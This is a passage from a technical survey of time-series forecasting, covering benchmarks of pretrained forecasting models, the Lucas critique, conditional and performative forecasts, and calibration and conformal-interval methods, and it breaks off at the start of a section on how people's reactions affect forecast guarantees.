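Builders compare their models mainly on public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 combinations of dataset, data frequency and forecast horizon, and the newer TIME has 98. *fev-bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from seven domains, 46 of which include additional inputs such as calendars or prices. The table shows results that Petralia and colleagues compiled in mid-October 2026. For GIFT-Eval and TIME, it gives the average error as a share of the seasonal naive method's error, so lower is better. For *fev-bench*, it gives the percentage reduction in error compared with a simple baseline, so higher is better.

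| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME | *fev-bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 0.658 | 0.626 | 39.5% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 37.8% |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion parameters | 0.696 | 0.642 | 32.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 0.662 | 35.5% |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 0.705 | 0.652 | 34.5% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 27.2% |

On GIFT-Eval, these models cut the seasonal naive method's error by 27% to 34%. Model size has a limited effect on accuracy. On *fev-bench*, the smallest Timestral model beats a Toto model with about 480 times as many parameters, and increasing Timestral's size fortyfold lowers its GIFT-Eval error by only 7%.

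The seasonal naive method is a weak baseline. The *BOOM leaderboard*, which the software company Datadog set up for computer monitoring data, includes stronger classical methods, though its pretrained models are older. Automatically configured ARIMA, a standard statistical model, had 0.824 times the error of a naive forecast, and automatic exponential smoothing had 0.842 times. Nine of ten pretrained models did better than both, with errors from 0.617 to 0.806, and Datadog's own model, Toto, did best. Pretrained models' uncertainty estimates also seem fairly reliable. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that five of these models were consistently better calibrated than two baselines.

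Small differences at the top of a leaderboard deserve less trust. *TW3Cast* (2026) counted 129 complete GIFT-Eval entries on 14 September 2026, and Timestral leads TimesFM-3 by only 1.4%. When so many teams reuse the same tests, a lead that small can come from tuning to the tests or from test series leaking into the training data. The ranking also mixes different ways of using a model. *TW3Cast*, for example, chooses among pretrained models after lightly fine-tuning them on the benchmark's training data, so its rank does not measure zero-shot accuracy. The statistician Rob Hyndman warns in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model with a narrow lead may be the wrong choice if it is much slower or does badly on new data. Speed is a minor concern for Timestral, which forecasts a day in 15-minute steps in about a tenth of a second or less on an ordinary server processor.

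Pretrained models are still less accurate than specialized models in some fields. On all three traffic datasets that Bishi and colleagues used, networks trained on data from the roads' sensors were more accurate than Chronos-2 and TimesFM, perhaps partly because those networks also use the connections between sensors.

Trends are another weakness. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, took real series, strengthened one feature at a time and measured how closely the change in a model's forecast matched the change in the outcome. A perfect response scores 0, and a forecast that stays the same scores 1. On the short-horizon part of GIFT-Eval, seven pretrained models scored between 0.63 for TimesFM-3 and 0.85 for Moirai 2.0. For steeper trends, a fitted straight line responded better than every pretrained model on all four sets of tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest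 the models pull their forecasts back towards the average.

The straight line has an advantage in this test because the steeper slope always continues into the forecast period. Real trends often flatten, and then some caution improves a forecast. In the growth phase of an epidemic, however, the same caution would make the forecast too low. Part of the weakness appears to come from how the models are trained. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 both to follow such changes and to forecast accurately, its response error on new series fell by 20% and its forecast error by 4%.

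### A small network and one household's electricity

Public benchmarks cannot measure how well a model forecasts data unlike anything its builders collected. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*. They first generated artificial series by adding sine waves together. TiRex and TimesFM forecast these series well when the waves combined into a regular cycle, but made much larger errors when the waves did not align and the window showed only part of the pattern.

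Karaouli and colleagues then compared TimesFM and SAMFormer on two years of daily electricity consumption from a single home. Both models received 128 days of history and forecast the next 128. TimesFM, with about 500 million parameters, had a mean absolute error of 4.49 after they fine-tuned it on this series. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters that they trained from scratch, had an error of 4.28. They conclude that a small dedicated model can be the better choice when the data differ from the pretraining data.

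The best counterevidence is in their own results, where TiRex, without any fine-tuning, had an error of 3.78 with the same window and horizon, lower than either model's. Karaouli and colleagues do not state whether the test days were the same, so this does not prove that TiRex was better, but it makes it hard to generalize from TimesFM to other pretrained models. The sample is also tiny. Each forecast and its history span 256 days, so two years of data contain fewer than three periods that don't overlap. They trained SAMFormer five times and report little variation, but this measures only the effect of random starting weights. Data from a different household or year could reverse the gap of 0.21.

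### The category-error argument

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the idea of a universal time-series model. They argue that time series are a container for data rather than a modality like images or language. Images share the laws of optics, so what a network learns about edges from photographs of cats also helps it with photographs of cars. Time series are just dated numbers, and spikes in a share price, a heartbeat and a turbine's vibration have only their shape in common. A drop to zero can mean that a battery's sensor has broken or that a shop has closed for the night.

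Dai and colleagues also make the argument mathematically. A learner needs less data if it can rely on symmetries, which are transformations that leave the rules of a domain intact. Rescaling is a symmetry for financial returns but not for electrocardiograms, where the height of a heartbeat can indicate disease. They argue that no transformation, other than leaving the data unchanged, is a symmetry of every domain, so a universal model has no common structure to use. In the worst case, the amount of data it needs then grows exponentially with the length of the series.

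This standard is higher than forecasting requires. Daily cycles, gradual change and lasting steps occur in many domains, and a model can benefit from learning them even though none occurs in every domain. The exponential bound applies to learning arbitrary functions, and real series are far from arbitrary. Rescaling does less damage in forecasting than in diagnosis because the software converts the forecast back to the original units. The car park example shows that it can still do harm.

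Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models do well on benchmarks but attribute much of this to memorisation and leaked test data. The best evidence against that explanation is a variant of Chronos-2 trained only on artificial series. It could not have memorised real series, yet according to Petralia and colleagues it performed only slightly worse than the full model.

A more troublesome argument is that histories that look the same can continue differently. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could come from a drifting share price, whose expected next value is 6, or from a machine that slows down as it approaches a setting of 10. The example does not quite work, because the machine's equation would produce 1, 2, 2.9, 3.7, 4.4. But a tank that fills by one unit an hour until a valve closes at 5 does produce 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its next value is 5. If the share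 price and the tank were equally common, a model that minimises squared error with a single number would predict 5.5, which is wrong for both.

A model that gives quantiles can instead put half the probability on 5 and half on 6, which is the right forecast for someone who knows only the five numbers. A small specialist model would do better only because its user knows that the series comes from a tank. Dai and colleagues largely agree. They object to pretraining without information about the domain, but they support large models for related fields such as electricity demand and traffic, and accept that a universal model is useful when a new series has little history.

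Their remaining objection is that a model given only past values cannot predict an outside intervention, such as a change of policy. This is true, but it applies equally to exponential smoothing or a small network fitted to one road. The remedy is to give the model more information, and both Chronos-2 and Timestral accept inputs whose future values the user already knows, such as the dates of planned road works. So far the benefit is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues removed additional inputs from the models they tested, accuracy in most cases improved or hardly changed.

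## The case for modelling causes

A pretrained model that receives the dates of planned road works can use them only if earlier road works had similar effects. If nobody has tried a change before, the forecaster has to know what produces the outcome. The causal view starts from this problem. On this view, a forecast stays accurate after a change only if it relies on relationships that the change does not alter.

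Many reliable relations in past data do not meet this standard. Suppose the police send an officer to direct traffic only on the busiest mornings. Trips take 30 minutes on those mornings and 20 on the others, so an officer's presence reliably predicts a slow trip. If the town then posts an officer every day, a model fitted to the old data forecasts 30 minutes every morning, even though officers speed up traffic. A causal model separates the officer's effect from that of the extra cars, and might forecast 18 minutes for an ordinary morning.

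### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to compare government policies. Many of these models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such comparisons were worthless, even if the models forecast well. The models' equations summarise the decisions of firms and households, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and therefore changes the equations used to evaluate it.

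Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and output. A producer whose price rises cannot tell at once whether demand for its own product has grown or all prices are going up. It assumes a bit of both and produces more. Output therefore rises when inflation is higher than people expected. With an illustrative slope of 0.5 and all quantities in per cent,

output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

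Suppose inflation has fluctuated around 2% for years and people expect 2%. An economist who fits a regression to those years finds

output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

This equation fits the past and predicts that raising inflation to 5% will lift output 1.5% above trend. That prediction may be right at first. But once people expect 5%, the gain is 0.5 × (5 − 5) = 0, because the constant, which is minus half the expected inflation rate, has changed from −1 to −2.5.

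An intercept correction would repair the forecast after a few errors, but by then the government would have chosen its policy. Lucas noted that the Wharton model, one of the large models of the time, forecast better with such corrections than in its published version. He took this as a sign that the parameters were drifting. Quick correction can handle drift in short-term forecasts, but it cannot predict the effects of a different policy.

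The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, it depends on how much of the variation in prices is specific to one product. If producers' output responds one for one to a change in their relative price, and product-specific changes and general price surprises both have a variance of 1, then half of a typical price rise is specific to the product and the slope is 0.5. If erratic policy raises the variance of general surprises to 3, the slope falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, because producers learn that most of a typical price rise is general. A surprise of three percentage points then raises output by 0.75% instead of 1.5%.

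Lucas used an investment tax credit to estimate how large such errors can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated the effect of these credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to end a recession offers a temporary credit, so that firms invest now instead of later. Lucas assumed that capital costs 14% a year and machines lose 15% of their value a year, so using a machine for a year costs 29% of its price. A permanent 10% credit lowers that cost by a tenth, or 2.9% of the price.

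If the credit lasts only one year, the machine is worth its full price again afterwards, so the firm keeps the whole 10% discount and saves 1.4% in capital costs, 11.4% in all. If the credit then returns after an average of five years, firms have a reason to wait in each year without it, because there is a 20% chance that next year's credit will reduce the value of the machines they already own. This adds another 1.7%, so switching the credit on has 13.1/2.9 = 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implies. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, since his calculation lets firms adjust fully within a year.

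Lucas proposed that economists estimate how behaviour varies with the rule a government follows. This can work for rules that people know and understand, but he saw no way to forecast the effects of improvised, unannounced changes. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, an early attempt to apply his argument, kept two existing models of the US economy but let people's expectations adjust to each simulated policy.

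### Forecasts that depend on the response

A conditional forecast gives a predicted outcome for each possible policy or response instead of a single number. For the main road, it might be 18 minutes with an officer and 20 without.

When people respond to a forecast, there may be no single number that is correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, give an example that fits a COVID-19 surge. The surge has a probability of 0.8 if the government does nothing and 0.25 if it intervenes, and the government intervenes whenever the published probability is above 0.5. If the forecast is 0.8, the government intervenes and the true probability becomes 0.25. If the forecast is 0.25, the government does nothing and the true probability is 0.8. No other number works either, because the response function has no fixed point,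 which would be a forecast equal to the probability that results from publishing it. But the conditional forecast "0.8 without intervention, 0.25 with it" is correct whatever the government does.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), proves when this remedy works. The forecaster must condition on variables that block every path from the forecast to the outcome, so that the forecast has no further influence once those variables are known. If the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision, conditioning on that decision is enough, provided that no hidden factor affects both.

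If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, conditioning on the intervention is no longer enough. The forecast itself might then lower the probability of a surge without intervention from 0.8 to 0.6, so the forecaster would have to condition on people's movements too. An open path from the forecast to the outcome is not always harmful, but a forecaster who knows only which variables affect which cannot rule out a response that would make every forecast wrong.

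A forecaster can avoid conditioning by giving up some information. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts, but that these may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the surge example, the forecaster could publish 0.5 with probability 5/11 and 0.501 with probability 6/11. Publishing 0.5 leads to a surge 80% of the time and publishing 0.501 leads to one 25% of the time, so a surge occurs 50% of the time overall. To the nearest per cent, the forecast is always 50% and is calibrated, but the government cannot learn from it what an intervention would achieve.

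### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

In December 2020, US researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to make conditional forecasts months ahead, whereas the Forecast Hub's forecasts covered only one to four weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, combining two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Four to nine teams ran their own models for each scenario, covering 12 to 52 weeks. The hub then averaged the teams' probabilities, so disagreement between teams widened the range of the combined forecast. From the fourth round on, it left the highest and lowest values out of the average.

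Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked the 14 rounds of projections that the hub published up to November 2022. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant took over, which happened in seven rounds. The teams lost some of that time because they took an average of five weeks to turn finished scenarios into published projections. Omicron made one further round obsolete before the hub could release it. After that, the organisers always included a new immune-escaping variant among the scenarios, and no later round failed for this reason.

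To judge the models separately from the scenarios, Howerton and colleagues kept only the scenarios and weeks that came closest to what happened, 31% of the total. The combined projections' 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. Outcomes fell outside the intervals about four times as often as they should have, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing coverage as near target. The typical individual model did far worse, with coverage of 40% to 42%.

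Two members of the evaluation team have since warned against relying on this method. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, point out that a projection can miss because the scenario did not come true or because the model was wrong, and that the two errors can hide each other. Suppose a model projects 950 hospital admissions if 80% of people get vaccinated. Only 70% do, and there are 1,000 admissions; with 80% there would have been 800. The visible error is

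950 − 1,000 = (950 − 800) + (800 − 1,000) = 150 − 200 = −50.

The model looks accurate to within 50 admissions, but it was 150 too high for the scenario it was meant to describe. Selecting scenarios that nearly came true reduces this problem, but it requires deciding how closely a scenario must match what happened, and a model that does well in those scenarios may do badly in the others.

Howerton and Lessler prefer to estimate the missing outcome, the 800 in this example, from places where vaccine uptake differed. This requires a good statistical model of how uptake affects admissions. Where there is none, they suggest rerunning each projection model with the actual uptake in each place, then estimating how its error varies with uptake. The modellers would have to rerun the models without using anything they have learned since making the original projections.

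Conditional forecasts also leave users to judge which condition will apply. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected from 31% fewer to 55% more hospitalisations than in the previous season, depending on variants and vaccine uptake. A hospital manager can hardly set a staffing level from that range without a view on which scenario is likely. The projections captured the combined peak of the three diseases but missed COVID-19's separate waves.

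### Scoring rules for conditional forecasts

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary proper scoring rule may reward a false one. Suppose a hospital asks for the success probabilities of two treatments and will use whichever has the higher forecast. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the hospital uses the first treatment and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.25 for the second, the hospital uses the second, and the expected score improves to 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19. The second treatment is worse for patients, but its outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the false forecast because no patient receives the first treatment.

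Boeken and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a scoring rule gives honest forecasters better expected scores for some events than for others, as the Brier score does, some responses to the forecast will make dishonesty the better strategy. They offer two remedies.

One solution is to reward the forecaster with the decision-maker's own result, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Honest forecasts then earn an expected 0.5, and the false claim earns 0.25. However, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would also earn 0.5, because they lead to the same treatment as honest forecasts. The hospital can fix this by adding a small accuracy bonus, such as 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts now earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while the exaggerated ones earn about 0.62. A forecaster who steers the hospital to the second treatment can expect at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The bonus has to be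 smaller than the difference between the treatments' expected results, so the hospital must know a lower limit for that difference in advance.

The other remedy is to remove the reward for choosing an easy event. This means keeping only the penalty term (f − p)² of the expected Brier score. The scorer does not know the true probability p but can estimate this term without bias from n patients who received the same treatment:

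(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

where s is the share of successes. With 9 successes among 20 patients and a forecast of 0.5, the result is 0.0025 − 0.0130 = −0.0105. Single estimates can be negative, but the average for a correct forecast is zero however hard the outcome is to predict. The method needs at least two patients for each treatment the hospital uses.

A false forecast for the first treatment no longer improves the score, but it doesn't worsen it either, as long as nobody receives that treatment. The hospital can ensure that false forecasts worsen the score by giving each treatment to some patients regardless of the forecast. Boeken and colleagues also show that a single round of retraining gives the correct model if every response keeps some chance of occurring, the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, there is enough data, and the model is flexible enough to represent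 the truth. They acknowledge that the condition on how the forecast affects the outcome may be hard to justify in practice.

### Wrong models and moving parameters

All of this assumes that somebody knows the causal relations or can learn them. The Scenario Modeling Hub's results are a reason for caution, because even in the weeks when the scenarios were closest to reality, the typical model's 95% intervals missed more than half of the outcomes. A wrong causal model can be more dangerous than a simple correlation, because its users trust it in conditions where nobody has tested it.

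A modeller can also be wrong about which parameters stay fixed. Lucas expected producers' responsiveness to relative prices to be fairly stable because it depends on technology and tastes, but both can change without any new policy. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that applies the Lucas critique to the remedy Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed. People with rational expectations should expect that the government may change its policy rule. Their behaviour under the old rule then already reflects the chance of a new one, so an economist who treats each rule as permanent will misinterpret that behaviour.

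Critics add that models that describe causes in detail have often forecast no better than simple ones. For example, Castle and Hendry's quickly adapting method forecast UK GDP after 2008 better than a conventional model did. About a third of the Forecast Hub's 27 models of COVID-19 deaths did no better than repeating the latest weekly figure. Lucas himself cites tests by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which models with drifting parameters forecast well in the short term compared with quite sophisticated models with fixed parameters.

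A causal model can be exactly right and still have no advantage in routine forecasting. For example, if a trip takes ten minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, using that rule to forecast tomorrow's travel time requires an estimate of tomorrow's car count. If the best available guess is today's count, the rule gives the same forecast as repeating today's travel time. Any mistake in the rule's estimated parameters then makes its forecast worse than simply repeating today's time.

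Defenders of causal models reply that these models are meant for questions about policy. Repeating yesterday's travel time may produce a forecast that is hard to beat, but it doesn't help a town decide whether to open another lane. Lucas argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can evaluate policies. By the same reasoning, a model that forecasts poorly in the short term may still be able to evaluate them.

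This is a fair defence of the purpose of causal models, but it removes the easiest way to test them. Evidence then has to come from places with different policies or from deliberate trials. If the town posts an officer on randomly chosen mornings, it can measure the officer's effect without a detailed model of traffic. That estimate may not hold once the officer is there every day, because drivers who had been taking the side road may hear that the main road is faster and return to it.

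## The case for guarantees that hold under any change

A causal model still works after a change only if the modeller has correctly identified what stays the same. Some statisticians and computer scientists try to avoid assuming that anything stays the same. They choose a property that good forecasts should have, such as calibration, and use past errors to correct each new forecast so that the property holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed how to do this for calibration. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer developed a simpler method, and Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès applied the idea to prediction intervals.

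*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a very weak property, which is that the average forecast should match the share of mornings on which an event, such as a slow trip, happens. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast, then states 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The first forecast is therefore 0, and each later one repeats the previous morning's outcome. After 1,000 mornings, the average forecast is within 0.001 of the share of slow mornings, whatever happened. But if slow and fast mornings alternate, starting with a slow one, every forecast is wrong even though the guarantee holds, so the usefulness of a guarantee depends on which property it covers.

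### Why a fixed rule cannot guarantee calibration

Calibration is more demanding, because the frequencies have to match for each stated probability separately. In 1985 Philip Dawid and David Oakes published counterexamples showing that no fixed rule can be calibrated for every sequence. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer recount Dawid's version in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). An opponent who knows the rule can work out the next forecast. If it is below 0.5, the opponent makes the event happen, and otherwise prevents it. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Drivers can have a similar effect when they avoid a road because congestion is forecast there, and so prevent the congestion.

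Foster and Vohra's solution, published in 1998, was to choose the forecast partly at random. The opponent may know the probabilities of the draw but has to fix the outcome before seeing its result. A simplified version, with forecasts limited to multiples of 0.1, works like this:

1. For each permitted forecast, keep a running total of outcome minus forecast over the mornings that received it.
2. Find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a total of zero or more and the higher one a total of zero or less. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
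3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make the weighted average of their totals zero.

Suppose the total is +2 at 0.4 and −3 at 0.5. The forecaster states 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. To see why this works, measure miscalibration by the sum of the squared totals. Stating a forecast p whose total is G changes that sum by 2G(y − p) + (y − p)², where y is the outcome. The second term is at most 1. The expected value of the first is

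2 × [0.6 × 2 × (y − 0.4) − 0.4 × 3 × (y − 0.5)] = 2 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The outcome y has cancelled out, so the opponent cannot influence this term. It is now proportional to the gap of 0.1 between permitted forecasts, so a finer grid makes it smaller.

An opponent who sees the draw first can make the trip slow after a forecast of 0.4 and fast after 0.5. This raises the expected term from 0.24 to 2.64, and a finer grid no longer helps.

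### Defensive forecasting

Vovk and colleagues describe a method that needs no random draw. They treat forecasting as a game against a sceptic who bets that the forecasts are wrong. Each morning has three steps:

1. The sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might state. A positive stake is a bet on a slow trip and a negative one a bet on a fast trip. The stake must vary continuously with p.
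2. The forecaster publishes p.
3. The outcome y becomes known, and the sceptic gains S(p)(y − p).

If S(p) is positive for every p, the forecaster states 1. The sceptic cannot gain, because y − 1 is either 0 or −1. If S(p) is negative for every p, the forecaster states 0, and the sceptic again cannot gain, because y − 0 is either 0 or 1. In all other cases S(p) is zero for some p, since a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The forecaster states that value of p, and the sceptic gains nothing. So the sceptic never gets richer, even if an opponent chooses the outcome after seeing the published forecast.

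To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster has to imagine a sceptic who would profit from poor calibration. Such a sceptic bets on a slow trip if earlier forecasts close to p were too low. The version that Vovk and colleagues tested uses

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum covers all earlier mornings and K is near 1 for similar forecasts and near 0 for very different ones. Suppose the forecaster stated 0.4 before a slow trip and 0.6 before a fast one. The errors are +0.6 and −0.6, and they cancel exactly halfway between the two forecasts, so the next forecast is 0.5.

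Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts approach 0.5 from both sides. Every forecast below 0.5 precedes a slow trip, and every forecast above it precedes a fast one. A test that separated 0.4999 from 0.5001 would expose the failure, but a continuous stake cannot. A driver who sees the forecast rounded to the nearest per cent reads "50%" every morning, and half the trips are slow. The forecaster apparently has to randomise to pass sharper tests as well, though *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Sham Kakade and Foster with noticing that very little randomness can be enough.

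Vovk and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated series of 1,000 coin flips, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the switch to zeros. After the switch to ones they rose, but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way up. A rule that forecasts roughly the share of ones so far would still have forecast about 0.25 after the 1,000 zeros.

### Calibration without information

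As Vovk and colleagues acknowledge, a forecaster who ignores all inputs can be perfectly calibrated, like the one in the earlier lorry example who always stated 0.7. Letting K compare the inputs as well as the forecasts fixes this, because the sceptic can then bet separately on delivery mornings. Somebody still has to decide which inputs matter, and each extra input leaves fewer past mornings to compare.

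Checking the forecasts and the inputs separately is not enough, a point made in *Predictions as statements and decisions*. Suppose half of all mornings are wet, and the forecaster states 0.4 and 0.6 equally often in both kinds of weather. The slow trips are distributed as follows:

| | After a forecast of 0.4 | After a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry mornings | 50% slow | 50% slow |
| Wet mornings | 30% slow | 70% slow |

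Each forecast is right on average, and so are the forecasts for each kind of weather, but they are off by ten percentage points in all four combinations of forecast and weather.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed, turns any model's past errors into prediction intervals. With 99 past errors and a coverage target of 90%, the interval extends on each side of the forecast by the 90th smallest error. If every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A shift in the data breaks this condition. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a simulation in which coverage fell to about 84% after the series' average changed.

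Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the intervals after every outcome. Let a be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let err(t) be 1 if the interval at time t misses the outcome and 0 if it does not. The forecaster builds each interval as if the target were an adjustable number a(t), then updates it:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − err(t)).

With a step size g of 0.05, a miss lowers a(t) by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a(t) by 0.005. These changes cancel out if one outcome in ten is a miss.

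The guarantee follows from the fact that a(t) cannot wander far. If it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so it cannot miss, and a(t) rises again. If a(t) exceeds 1, the interval is empty and certain to miss, so a(t) falls. One step changes a(t) by less than g, so it always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up T updates gives

average miss rate − a = (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (gT),

and the size of the right-hand side is at most

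(max{a(1), 1 − a(1)} + g) / (gT).

With a(1) = 0.1, g = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the miss rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. The equation gives a tighter limit on the upper side, which matters most. Since a(T+1) is never below −0.05, the miss rate cannot exceed 10% by more than 0.15/50, or 0.3 percentage points.

This holds for any data. However, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments because larger step sizes make the intervals' width fluctuate more. With that step size, the general bound for 1,000 steps is 0.181, almost ten times as large.

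In their tests, the method did much better than the bound requires. When they forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, the method performed well on all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which intervals with a fixed a(t) failed during the 2008 financial crisis. They also reconstructed county-level forecasts for the 2020 US election night, with counties reporting from east to west. Fixed intervals lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed close to 90%.

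Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage in the stock results over about two years of trading, so a failure lasting a few weeks would barely show. The results also depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility. Without that step, coverage swung much further from 90%.

### A bad month and an infinite interval

Suppose a travel-time model's past errors never exceeded four minutes, and road works then make every forecast ten minutes too low. The operator uses g = 0.05 but changes neither the model nor the list of past errors. The intervals miss on the first three mornings, and a(t) falls from 0.1 to 0.055, 0.010 and −0.035. For the next seven mornings, the interval is infinite, so it includes every possible travel time. On the eleventh morning, a(t) is back at 0, the interval reaches four minutes either side of the forecast, and it misses again. Nine more infinite intervals follow, then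 another miss, and this pattern repeats.

From the fourth morning on, coverage settles at the promised 90%, but a commuter learns nothing from the intervals. With g = 0.005, they would miss 23 mornings in a row, about a working month, before becoming infinite. Those misses would add only 2.3 percentage points to the miss rate over 1,000 mornings.

An operator can reduce the problem by adding new errors to the list, but infinite intervals also occur in realistic use. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, forecast Amazon's share price with a step size of 0.1. Adaptive conformal inference kept coverage very close to 90%, but it did this by frequently returning infinite intervals. They point out that without assumptions about the data, only infinite intervals could guarantee coverage at each step. This is why *Unifying Different Theories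 of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage on average over time a weaker guarantee.

### Conformal PID control and other variants

Angelopoulos and colleagues borrow their method from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use to keep a machine at a set point. The first of its three parts adjusts the interval's half-width q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + h(err(t) − a).

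With h = 2 minutes, a miss adds 1.8 minutes to each side of the interval and a hit removes 0.2. In the road works example, q rises from 4 minutes to 5.8, 7.6, 9.4 and 11.2. The interval misses on four mornings and covers the outcome on the fifth, without becoming infinite. It narrows slowly, though. If the works end when q is 11, q takes 35 mornings of hits to return to 4.

This part guarantees long-run coverage as long as the errors have an upper limit, which the forecaster does not need to know. The second part corrects persistent failures using the running total of excess misses, and extends the guarantee to errors of any size. The correction Angelopoulos and colleagues chose can make an interval infinite if the total grows large enough.

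The third part is a separate model that forecasts the next error. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the Forecast Hub ensemble's 80% intervals covered the outcome twice, and the corrected intervals covered it seven times. Much of the gain seems to come from the error model, which could use the ensemble's errors in other states that had the wave at about the same time. This relies on California resembling those states, which the guarantee does not require. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that an error model can make intervals less stable if the errors have no predictable pattern.

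*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) also adds a prediction, here of which of several states the series is in. Other variants avoid choosing a single step size. DtACI and AgACI combine several versions of adaptive conformal inference that react at different speeds. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents PID-Expert, which averages many PID controllers and gives more weight to those with narrow intervals and few misses.

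Liu and colleagues compared these methods on hourly trips in Washington's bike-share system from May 2025 to May 2026, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows coverage and average interval width, in trips per hour, for two of the forecasting models they used. The last column gives the lowest coverage over any 500 consecutive steps, averaged over 100 runs of a simulation in which the series' average suddenly began to swing much more widely and later became steadier.

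| Method | Bike trips, random walk with drift | Bike trips, neural network | Simulated jump, lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 89.6%, width 881 | 89.4%, width 334 | 86.1% |
| AgACI | 90.6%, width 899 | 90.3%, width 349 | 84.8% |
| Conformal PID | 89.9%, width 911 | 89.9%, width 355 | 88.8% |
| PID-Expert | 89.8%, width 867 | 90.0%, width 332 | 87.3% |

On the bike data, all four methods achieved coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the 90% target, and their interval widths differed by only about 5% to 7%. Replacing the random walk with the neural network narrowed the intervals by more than 60%, so the choice of forecasting model affected how informative the intervals were much more than the choice of method did. Results were similar for the electricity demand of 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, where coverage ranged from 89.9% to 90.3% across these methods and all the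 forecasting models.

Both sets of real-data figures are averages over the whole test period, so they don't show how coverage changed when bike use fell sharply in winter or when electricity demand dropped at the end of the year. The simulation shows more clearly what happens around a shift. When the swings became larger, coverage fell temporarily for every method. Some of the dip in the table is due to chance, since even in a simulation without any shift the lowest coverage was 87.5% for AgACI and 89.2% for conformal PID. When the swings became smaller again, coverage rose above the target, and it stayed there longest for DtACI and AgACI because their intervals stayed too wide.

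### What people may see before they react

People who react to a forecast can undermine some of these guarantees, depending on what they know before the outcome is settled:

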